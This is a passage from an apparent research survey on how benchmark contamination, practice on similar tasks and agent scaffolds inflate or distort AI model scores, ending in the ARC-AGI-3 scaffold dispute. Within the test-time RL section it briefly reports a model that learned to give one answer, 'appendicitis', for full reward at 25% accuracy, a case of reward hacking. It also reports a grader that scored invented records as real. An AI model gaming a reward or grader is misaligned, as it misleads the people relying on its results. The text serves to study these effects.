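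Leaks may well change the best models' scores very little now, because a model that can solve a problem anyway gains nothing from having seen the answer. Zhang and colleagues favour this explanation for the GSM1k results, partly because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family with no sign of an inflated score. Mistral seems unlikely to have filtered its data carefully for that model alone.

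Newer results also support this view. When Wu and colleagues removed the SWE-bench Verified tasks they judged to have leaked, the overall success rate showed a relative drop of 42.5% for 2023 models but only 5.2% for 2025 models. According to *Section 6*, Claude Mythos Preview kept its lead on SWE-bench however strictly Anthropic filtered out tasks that models might have memorised. On CharXiv, a chart-reading benchmark, the model scored 83.2% on the original questions and 85.1% on new variants.

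A small average effect can still decide whether a model passes a threshold. In Wu and colleagues' data, the top submission scored 78.8% on all 500 tasks but 74.7% on the 174 that remained after filtering, so it would have passed a 75% threshold only on the full benchmark.

The effect may also be larger on difficult tasks. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that once a benchmark has leaked and is nearly saturated, most of the useful information is in the few hard questions that haven't leaked. On tasks rated at one to four hours of human work, filtering cut the success rate of each of the ten leading submissions by at least a fifth.

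But that result rests on few tasks. The top submission's score went from 19 out of 42 to 9 out of 25, a change that could easily be due to chance. The ten submissions are not independent evidence either, because they attempted the same tasks and seven used models from the same family. The remaining tasks may also be harder for other reasons, since programmers later removed or rewrote the fixes for many of them.

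Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by disguising each task instead of removing it. They reworded the description, renamed the code, reordered it and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. Success fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models, most of them small or inexpensive. To check that the disguise hadn't simply made the tasks harder, they applied it to the 110 newer tasks as well. The effect of familiarity is then roughly

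(original score − disguised score on old tasks) − (original score − disguised score on new tasks).

For GPT-5.4-mini, this gives (46.8 − 35.6) − (17.3 − 17.3) = 11.2 points.

The comparison on new tasks is weak because GPT-5.4-mini solved only 19 of the 110. If the disguise had reduced its success by the same proportion as on the old tasks, it would have solved four or five fewer, which is hard to distinguish from chance. The disguise also hides useful knowledge along with remembered answers. Even a programmer with real skill in Django would work more slowly if someone renamed everything in it.

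Testing a model on new bugs from the same well-known projects could separate familiarity with a project from memorised answers. A model familiar with Django should do well on both old and new Django bugs of similar difficulty, and disguising the bugs should lower both scores about equally. If the model has memorised the answers, it should do better on the old bugs and lose more when they are disguised. A developer could test the effect of leaked answers more directly by training two copies of a model, one with the benchmark's answers in its data and one without, and comparing their scores.

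## Whether the model practised on the same kind of task

A model can do well on questions it has never seen because it has practised on many others like them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. The term covers any use of knowledge about a benchmark's tasks during training, except training on its actual questions. Some developers add example questions and answers to their pretraining data. Others rewrite ordinary text to look more like a quiz, or try several data mixtures and keep the one that gives the best benchmark scores.

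Practising on the same kind of task isn't cheating, and some practice is necessary, since a model that has only learned to continue web pages may not answer a question at all. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare it to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and it became normal.

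Whether practice undermines a threshold depends on what the threshold is for. A hospital that wants a model to sort patient records should welcome practice at that task. But if the score is supposed to show general ability, practice may let one model pass while an equally able one fails.

### Why held-out questions don't reveal practice

Suppose practice adds 10 points on any question of a certain type. A model that would have scored 75% without practice now scores 85% on both the public and the held-out questions, so the comparison that revealed inflated GSM8K scores would show no gap.

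Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested how far this goes. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. One copy of a small model practised on a benchmark's official training questions. Another practised on the test questions themselves. The researchers then calculated

gap = (score after practising on the test − score after practising on the training set) / score after practising on the test.

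On HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.2% before any practice. It scored 75.2% after practising on the training questions and 75.6% after practising on the test questions, a gap of 0.5%. Practising on the training questions therefore gave almost all the benefit of practising on the test itself. The gaps were also close to zero on three mathematics benchmarks.

The 23-point gain was real, in that the model could answer more HeadQA questions, including ones it hadn't practised on. But Chen and colleagues also found that models trained this way performed poorly when the difficulty or the kind of problem changed, a weakness the ordinary test split had not revealed.

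Checks for leaked questions don't help much in showing whether a model practised on the same kind of task. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a thorough check that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark tasks, looking for shared text, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a check can catch a copied or paraphrased task, but it isn't meant to catch a new task in the same format.

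### Giving every model the same practice

Because practice is hard to detect and nobody is likely to stop it, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same large amount of practice before the test. Researchers now call this train-before-test.

They tried it on 56 base models, meaning models without the later tuning that turns them into assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers split them at November 2023, around when developers began to describe benchmark-like material in their pretraining data, and fitted the equation

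accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN.

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the computing power used in pretraining, and c is the point where scores start to rise above guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same computing power. That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

Then they fine-tuned all 56 models on the same material. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones. Afterwards the difference between the two groups was about half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

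To check the explanation, the researchers recreated the lead. They fine-tuned some copies of the older models and left others unchanged, which produced gaps of 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. Giving both groups further practice removed those gaps too.

A second check changed only the format. ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag (a test of common sense) are normally scored by which answer the model rates as the most probable continuation of the question, without showing it a list of options. In that format, newer and older models were about equal. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to choose one, as MMLU does, the newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC Challenge and 11.4 on HellaSwag. The questions were the same in both formats, so memorising them is unlikely to explain the lead. When the researchers removed the list of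 options from MMLU, most of the newer models' lead there disappeared.

The case is stronger for MMLU than for GSM8K, because the MMLU practice material was largely reading comprehension, which can't have taught the older models much of the law or biology that MMLU asks about. The 600,000 mathematics examples used as practice for GSM8K may well have taught some mathematics. If the newer models had learned real mathematical skills in pretraining, and the older ones then learned the same skills in fine-tuning, their scores would also have converged.

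The newer models were still better. The equation compares models at equal computing power, and developers kept using more of it. Newer models also tend to be smaller for the computing power used to train them, which makes them cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B, for example, roughly matched Llama 2 70B with about a ninth as many parameters.

Practice can also make an ability seem to appear suddenly. Without practice, the older models needed about 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations of pretraining before they beat random guessing on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, they needed about a twentieth of that. A model that jumps past a threshold may therefore have had most of the ability well before the jump.

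### Rankings after equal practice

If practice distorts scores, two benchmarks of the same skill may rank the same models quite differently, because each model has been trained more for one than the other. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, looked for this in 61 models on 24 benchmarks. They fine-tuned every model separately for every benchmark, producing 1,464 fine-tuned models.

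They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties,

share of model pairs that both benchmarks put in the same order = (1 + tau) / 2.

The average tau rose from 0.52 to 0.76, so the average share of model pairs in the same order on both benchmarks rose from 76% to 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Between the two mathematics benchmarks, tau rose from 0.55 to 0.84.

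Agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, since heavy fine-tuning might itself impose the same order everywhere. But Zhang and colleagues found that the order largely existed before fine-tuning. They ranked the base models by how well each predicted fresh text from 2025, and this ranking agreed closely with the rankings after fine-tuning, with an average tau of 0.78.

The choice of benchmarks may have helped the method somewhat. The researchers excluded six benchmarks on which fine-tuning had odd effects, for instance because it failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. No model had more than 14 billion parameters, so frontier models might behave differently.

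Zhang and colleagues describe the result as a measure of a model's potential, which someone needs to know when choosing a model to adapt for a specialised job. Someone who will use the model without adapting it needs the ordinary score.

### Practising on the benchmark itself

Train-before-test needs suitable practice material, which many benchmarks don't have. The choice of material also greatly affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections, and its MATH-500 scores varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative has the model practise on the benchmark's own questions, with the answer to only one of them.

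The first stage teaches the format. The researchers pick one question with a known answer, and the model attempts it 32 times in each round. Reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that reach the right answer. For MATH-500 they used one of the easiest questions.

In the second stage, the model works through the remaining questions without their answers. It again attempts each question 32 times, and the method treats the most common answer as correct. If 20 of the 32 attempts give the answer 12, training makes the model more likely to answer 12, whether or not that is right. After 300 rounds of four questions each, the researchers test the model on the same questions.

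Both stages can be necessary. On a benchmark of hospital cases, one small model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. All its attempts then gave the same answer, which earned the full reward, but its accuracy was 25%.

To check whether practising on the test questions had contaminated the results, Wang and Heckel trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on both halves. The scores on the two halves were almost the same, so the models hadn't simply memorised answers to particular questions.

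The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model specialised in mathematics, and several variants that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. The variants' previously published scores were on average 27.07 points higher than the base model's. After all the models had gone through the two stages, the gap nearly disappeared, and the base model beat several of the variants. The results were similar with a smaller model and across four mathematics benchmarks.

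DeepSeek-R1-Distill was an exception and kept a consistent advantage. Its developers had trained it on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a strong teacher can improve reasoning in a way that practice on the task doesn't. The exception also makes the main result more believable, because it shows that the method doesn't push every model to the same score.

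### What the vanished lead means

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning may come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning, but there are several reasons to be cautious about this conclusion.

The 27.07 points probably don't measure familiarity alone, because the scores before practice came from earlier papers and the scores afterwards came from the researchers' own tests. A Llama model shows how much this could matter. Its base version rose from a published 0.6% on MATH-500 to 40.5% after practice, while its fine-tuned variant fell from a published 50.0% to 46.3%. Practice is unlikely to have made the variant worse at mathematics, so some of that fall may come from different test conditions. The base version's score of 0.6% also suggests that it wasn't giving answers in a form the grader could use.

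The second difficulty is that practice may teach the model new skills as well as reveal those it already had. Several of the variants came from reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the two-stage method uses the same kind of training, so it arguably turns the base model into another fine-tuned variant. If so, equal scores afterwards show that the variants' gains are easy to reproduce, but not whether those gains were real.

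Still, the second stage gives the model very little new information. Majority voting reinforces the answers a model already favours, so it mostly makes the model more consistent on questions it could already solve some of the time. That fits the view that the base model had most of the ability, though consistency is valuable to anyone who relies on the answers.

The models were also small, with 7 billion parameters or fewer in the main experiment. Frontier models have had far more training of every kind, and it isn't obvious that equal practice would close the gaps between them. Few outsiders could test this, because the method needs access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the leading commercial developers don't release theirs. Wang and Heckel note that majority voting is also a poor guide for writing code, because agreement between attempts doesn't reliably show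 that a program is correct. The method therefore can't be used on many of the benchmarks developers now compete on.

How easily a model adapts to a task may also be worth measuring. Suppose two models both reach 80% after practice, but one needs 100 examples and the other needs 100,000. Most people would call the first more intelligent, yet the two would get the same train-before-test score if both trained on 100,000 examples. Publishing scores after, say, 0, 100 and 10,000 examples would show the difference. The task would have to be new to both models, because a model that had already practised it would start with a high score and have little left to gain.

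### Training environments built like benchmarks

Models now do much of their practice in reinforcement-learning environments. Each environment has a task, a workspace (such as a computer with a set of files) and an automatic grader. A coding benchmark has the same parts, so a developer can easily build thousands of new tasks in a benchmark's format. According to *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026), the usual evidence that such training worked is a higher score on a benchmark with the same format as the training data.

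They work at Surge AI, which sells training data. In their own study, they trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. Of these, 1,000 follow the format of SWE-bench and 700 follow that of Terminal-Bench, which tests work on a command line. The reward was the share of hidden checks the model passed, but it dropped to zero if the model broke a feature that already worked. The table shows the share of tasks solved before and after this training.

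| Benchmark | Main difference from the training tasks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Same format | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Same format, new scaffold | 67.4% | 82.0% |
| DeepSWE | Larger features to build | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | Harder tasks, open internet | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Revised version of Terminal-Bench 3 | 0.0% | 7.6% |
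| SWE-Marathon | Projects lasting hours, new scaffold | 5.0% | 25.0% |

If the model had learned only a format, its gains should have been largest on benchmarks with that format. They weren't, although SWE-Bench Pro has many broken tasks and so less room for improvement. The last four benchmarks in the table came out after Surge had collected its training tasks. Individual results are uncertain because each comes from a single run, and the 20-point gain on SWE-Marathon is four extra tasks out of 20. Across the newer benchmarks combined, however, the improvement is hard to attribute to chance (p = 0.004).

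Mehta and colleagues also read some of the tasks that only the trained model had solved. The original model had often built most of a feature but missed one requirement, or tested only the cases its code already handled. The trained model checked its work against the full description. On one task with no reference program for unpacking compressed files, it first wrote a program to compress files so that it could test its unpacking program.

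These are good habits for a programmer, but they are also especially useful on benchmarks. All the training tasks come with a precise description and a hidden grader, as coding benchmarks generally do. At work, people often describe their needs poorly and change their minds later. The study doesn't test the model on that kind of work, or on anything other than coding.

Some evidence suggests that training in one field can improve performance in another. Mehta and colleagues cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, with no software engineering, raised a model's SWE-Bench Pro score from 20.5% to 26.3%. *EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026), also from Surge, credits the transfer from its simulated workplace partly to the variety and realism of the tasks.

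Some claims of transfer rest on weaker evidence. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) trained a model to build applications and found that its scores on other abilities, such as mathematics and following instructions, held steady or rose modestly. The paper presents this as a sign of transferable skills. Steady scores show that the training did not damage those abilities, but we would also expect them if the model had improved only at building applications.

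The clearest evidence of narrow gains comes from Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*. They trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters in one of five simple environments, such as an online shop, a household or a crafting game, and tested them in all five. Scores in the environment used for training rose by 15 to 79 points. In the other four, they rose by an average of only 3.3 points for the smaller model and 3.4 for the larger.

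Transfer was better between similar environments. Practice in searching for answers to questions raised the larger model's score in the online shop by 18 points, because the shop also rewards good searches. But practice in BabyAI, a grid world, cut its shop score from 28.6% to 10.3%. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that the model had come to depend on the list.

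The two studies differ in too many ways for us to tell why one found so much more transfer. Kimi is more than a hundred times larger than the models Xi and colleagues used, and its training tasks were more varied. All six of its tests were also in the same field as its training, whereas Xi and colleagues used environments with little in common, such as a household and a search engine.

Xi and colleagues also trained models in all five environments, either one after another or mixed together, and got strong results across the set. A developer trying to raise a composite score could likewise build a training environment for each benchmark in it. Every part of the score would then rise, and the model would look more general, even if it had gained only a few points on a task outside the set.

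## How much of the score comes from the scaffold

Practice raises a score by changing the model, but a developer can also raise it by changing only the scaffold around the model. The scaffold matters most on long tasks, where it affects each of the dozens of steps the model may take.

### What a scaffold decides

Between steps, a language model keeps only what the scaffold puts into its next prompt, and its replies do nothing until the scaffold carries them out. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six parts. The examples in the table are for a model fixing a bug.

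| Part | Example of what the scaffold decides |
|---|---|
| Observation | How much of an error message the model sees |
| Context | Which earlier steps stay in the context window once it fills up |
| Control | Whether the model gets another try after a failure, and when to stop |
| Action | Which tools the model can call, and in what format |
| State | Which files and notes carry over to later steps |
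| Verification | Whether anything checks the fix before the scaffold submits it |

Small choices in the scaffold can decide whether a model solves a task. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Kimi K3 had to move text in an image. Kimi ran an image editor with a script that lacked the closing command, so the editor waited indefinitely. One scaffold, PI, sets no time limit on commands, so the model received no further message and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output. When Kimi made the same mistake in a second scaffold, openJiuwen, it received a timeout message after 300 seconds. It then worked out which command was missing, found that the editor had already written the image, and passed.

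### One model under different scaffolds

Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with the standard scaffold of SEAL, Scale AI's leaderboard, and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the six leading models were 4.9 points apart on the standard scaffold. Changing Claude's scaffold therefore made nearly twice as much difference as switching between the highest- and lowest-scoring of those six models.

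Both figures come from a web page by Morph, a company that sells tools for coding agents. On the same page, Morph credits its search tool, WarpGrep, with a gain of 2.1 to 2.2 points, enough to change the order of Claude Opus 4.6 and MiniMax 2.5. Morph has a commercial interest in convincing people that scaffolds matter. The comparison also isn't a controlled experiment, because different teams built the two scaffolds, which differ in many ways.

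Another widely quoted example has a better source, the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, cite its results for Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 52.1% with one scaffold and 57.8% with another. The first run used 256.9 million input tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and the second used 3.9 million. The higher-scoring run therefore used far fewer tokens, although Vats and Golev's description of a 65-fold token difference "for a 5.7-point accuracy gain" suggests that the extra tokens raised the score.

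In their own experiment, Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from a related benchmark. Each model's pass rates were within 8 percentage points of each other across the scaffolds, and most of the differences could easily be due to chance. But the scaffold that used the most tokens per solved task used about 40 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Vats and Golev think some of this gap may reflect how each scaffold counts tokens.

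Independent testers have found larger effects on SWE-bench Verified. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, an academic project, tested GPT-5 on 50 of the benchmark's tasks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that the model scored 46% with a scaffold built for coding and 12% with a general-purpose one.

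Other parts of the test setup can affect the score more than the scaffold does. Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 companies that host the model. The Decoder reports that it scored around 80% through some hosts and below 40% through others, partly because some answers were cut off and some token limits were lower than advertised.

In an extreme case, the scaffold accounts for almost all of the score. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which an agent fetches records from an unreliable data service, removes duplicates and submits the rest. Claude and Kimi both averaged 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. The standard scaffold handled retries, duplicates and submission. The grader checked only the form of the answer, so invented records scored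 as well as real ones.

The researchers then left those decisions to the models and graded the models' records against the true records. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. Changing the grader alone made no difference, because with the old scaffold every model submitted the same data. The researchers conclude that a benchmark supports a claim about a model only if the model makes the decisions the benchmark is supposed to measure.

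A bare scaffold also affects the score, though. The zeros reflect both bad decisions and failures to write out every record, a mechanical task that the fuller scaffold had done for the models.

### Splitting a difference into model, scaffold and interaction

To find out how much of the variation in scores comes from scaffolds, researchers can run several models in several scaffolds and fill in a grid. Zhang, Xu and colleagues split the variance of the scores in such a grid into three parts:

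total variance = model part + scaffold part + interaction.

The model part is the variance between models once each model's scores are averaged across scaffolds. The scaffold part is the same calculation with models and scaffolds swapped. The interaction is the remaining variance, which is large when a scaffold helps some models much more than others.

Suppose two models score as follows, in per cent.

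| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 46 | 55 | 50.5 |
| Model B | 50 | 52 | 51 |
| Average | 48 | 53.5 | 50.75 |

Each model's average differs from the overall average of 50.75 by 0.25, so the model part is 0.25² ≈ 0.06. Each scaffold's average differs from it by 2.75, so the scaffold part is 2.75² ≈ 7.56.

If the two effects added up, model A would score 50.75 − 0.25 − 2.75 = 47.75 with scaffold 1. It scores 46, which is 1.75 lower. The other three scores also differ by 1.75 from what addition predicts, so the interaction part of the variance is 1.75² ≈ 3.06. The scaffold part makes up 71% of the total variance, which is about 10.69.

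Model B leads by 4 points with scaffold 1, and model A leads by 3 with scaffold 2. These differences nearly cancel out in the averages, so the part attributed to the model is tiny even though the models perform differently with each scaffold. The differences show up as interaction instead. With a threshold of 54%, only model A with scaffold 2 would pass. With a threshold of 49%, model B would pass with either scaffold, but model A would still need scaffold 2.

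There are two sound ways to compare models under these conditions. Fixed-scaffold testing runs every model in the same named scaffold. It produces a clear ranking, but here whether A or B came first would depend on which scaffold the tester picked. Factorial testing runs every model in every scaffold, which reveals the reversal but takes at least twice as many runs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept both methods as long as testers publish the details of the scaffold. They object to the common practice of comparing scores from different, undisclosed scaffolds and attributing the difference to the models.

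### Whether scaffolds matter more than models

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that, on long tasks, the scaffold often affects performance more than the choice among comparable leading models. To test this, they ran GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice in each of three scaffolds. The improved scaffold added retries for failed steps and context compression to the minimal one. The full scaffold also checked the model's work at every step, detected loops and could return to an earlier state.

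| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Splitting the variance in scores into three parts gives 0.56 for the model, 16.67 for the scaffold and 1.81 for the interaction between them. The paper's headline figure is that scaffold variance is 7.8 times model variance, but each is calculated within single rows or columns, which adds the interaction to both. The variance of the scaffold averages is about 30 times that of the model averages.

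Much of that ratio comes from the design of the experiment. The researchers chose three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and three scaffolds of very different quality. They don't claim that the ratio is universal, and they acknowledge that nobody has a good definition of "comparable" models, since the leaderboards used to judge this also combine the effects of model and scaffold.

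They also count six ranking reversals out of a possible nine. Three of these depend on a half-point lead, which is one extra task solved in one of the two runs.

In an October 2026 study, Li and colleagues used a wider range of models. They ran five, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, in four scaffolds on three sets of computer tasks. Splitting their published scores in the same way gives very different results.

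| Test | Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 3 models, 3 scaffolds | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| TUA-Bench (general terminal use) | 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 33% | 30% | 37% |
| ALE-CLI (professional work) | 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 (hard command-line tasks) | 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 88% | 2% | 10% |

The first and last rows show nearly opposite results. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro never scored above 10% and GPT-6 Astra never scored below 49%, so no scaffold could close the gap. With only Claude and GPT in the grid, the interaction between model and scaffold becomes the largest part, at 46%. Whether scaffolds matter more than models therefore depends heavily on which models are compared.

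A scaffold's effect on the score can depend heavily on the model. In OpenHands, an open-source scaffold, Claude solved 36 of the 63 tasks and GPT solved 31. In PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, since only one run per task counted. Luck is a much less likely explanation for its drop of 17 tasks in PI.

A developer's own scaffold wasn't reliably the best one for its model either. Claude did best in Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks, but GPT never did best in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three. The researchers built the openJiuwen agent themselves from an open framework and, on two of the benchmarks, added a reminder of the time remaining, so it may have had a small advantage.

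Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that recovery from errors is a property of the scaffold, and that a better model cannot make up for a scaffold that gives it no feedback. Li and colleagues' records support only part of this. They examined 192 responses to failures and found that the model started 180 of them without prompting from the scaffold. The scaffold contributed mainly by reporting failures to the model. A capable model can arrange some of that feedback itself. In PI, which has no time limit on commands, GPT set its own limit on more than half of its shell commands.

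In a second study from October, *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,859 runs on 22 benchmarks. In their pooled analysis of nine of the benchmarks, models and scaffolds were about equally likely to have the larger average effect. But they estimated an 84% probability that scaffold effects varied more from task to task than model effects did.

A scaffold can change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. In Vats and Golev's experiment, Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 50% of the tasks in both OpenCode and OpenHands. Across the two models they tested, OpenHands did much better than OpenCode at writing new programs (69% against 38%), while OpenCode did better at fixing bugs (75% against 62%). There were only 16 attempts at each kind of task in each scaffold, so these figures are rough. But a benchmark with more bug fixes and fewer new programs could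 favour a different scaffold.

Hardy and colleagues also measured how closely two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, where 1 means complete agreement. Their estimates ranged from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Most of these benchmarks had results from only two or three scaffolds, so the estimates are uncertain. The Online-Mind2Web figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 0.58.

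Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't remove this uncertainty. The reliability of a model ranking is

M / (M + T/t + S/s + E/(t × s)),

where M is the lasting variation between models. T is the variation in how well particular models suit particular tasks, S is the same for scaffolds, and E is everything else. The test has t tasks and s scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the terms with t shrink towards zero, leaving M / (M + S/s). If M and S are equal, a leaderboard with one scaffold can't exceed a reliability of 0.5 with any number of tasks, whereas one with four scaffolds can reach 0.8. On Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues estimate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

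This formula leaves out the average effect of a scaffold, because adding 5 points to every model's score doesn't change the ranking. But those 5 points can take a model past a threshold. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on every benchmark, so scaffolds are a bigger concern when setting a threshold than when only ranking models.

### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

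The most public argument about scaffolds has been over ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules an agent has to learn by trying things and remembering what happened. The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need.

ARC Prize originally tested every model through the same plain interface, with no scaffold built for the games, because it wanted to measure the model's own intelligence and not what people had built into the software around it. A test with Duke University supported that decision. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-made scaffold scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

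In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's official score was only 7.8%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.2% for Anthropic's new model, which was tested at only one level of reasoning effort because time was short. Sol's result puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved long-standing problems in mathematics.

OpenAI examined Sol's attempts and blamed two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on every turn. The scaffold also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and to use compaction when a session gets long, and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex.

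With the official scaffold, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. With its reasoning retained and compaction turned on, it scored 38.3% and produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. It recommended that people comparing models retain reasoning and turn on compaction.

The Decoder's headline *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares scores from two different test sets. OpenAI measured GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% itself, on public games. ARC Prize measured Opus 5's 30.2% on its semi-private set, which it keeps unpublished and uses to test commercial models.

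Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of OpenAI's argument but, The Decoder reports, still ruled out scaffolds built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings if they were available to every customer and not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He saw "a potential parity issue" in letting each company use different settings, but considered it acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and the cost.

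When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize published results for two scaffolds. The Standard harness is the shared interface, and only the notes the model chooses to write carry over between moves. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the score and cost of each run on the semi-private games.

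| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

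The best scores with the two scaffolds are 37 points apart. At the same effort setting, the difference ranges from 36 points at maximum to about 80 at low. Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter scored higher than Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness, and cost less. One likely reason is that a model has less to work out on each move if it keeps its earlier conclusions. The small differences within the Provider Adapter column mean little, since ARC Prize doesn't average scores over several runs.

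The model also made a large difference. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, 55 points higher. The harness discarded both models' reasoning, so a better model can score much higher even without retained reasoning.

In its launch post, OpenAI listed Astra at 99.9%, Sol at 7.8% and Opus 5 at 30.2% in the same row. OpenAI explained in a footnote that Astra had used OpenAI's scaffold, with two changed settings that "do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3". Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the improvement between OpenAI's own models appeared to be 92 points instead of 55. Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had argued that Sol's 7.8% was misleading for this reason. TNW admitted that its launch coverage had repeated the comparison without mentioning the scaffolds.

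OpenAI has a strong case that the Provider Adapter tests what its customers get. Developers can turn on the same settings through OpenAI's ordinary service, and the settings help with any long task. ARC Prize also aims to give people and AI systems the same testing procedure, but discarding a model's reasoning after each move puts the model at a disadvantage, because the human testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next.

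The Provider Adapter also seems compatible with what the benchmark is meant to measure. ARC Prize lists four abilities: exploring, building a model of the game, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. Deciding which notes to keep isn't one of them, although it helps with them. Under the rule from the ComtradeBench audit, the Provider Adapter would be a problem only if it did one of those four things in place of the model.

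ARC Prize favours the Standard harness because it gives every company's model the same information through the same interface. If each company brings its own memory system, a higher score may come from a better memory system, and outsiders can't see the reasoning that Astra carries forward. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, deciding for itself what to write down. The ranking may still be unfair, because a shared interface can suit some models better than others, as Li and colleagues' results for Claude and GPT show.

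ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result with separate labels, which is sensible because they answer different questions.

| Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Sol 7.8%, Astra 62.7% (Standard harness) | How well does each model play when only its own written notes carry over, through an interface all models share? |
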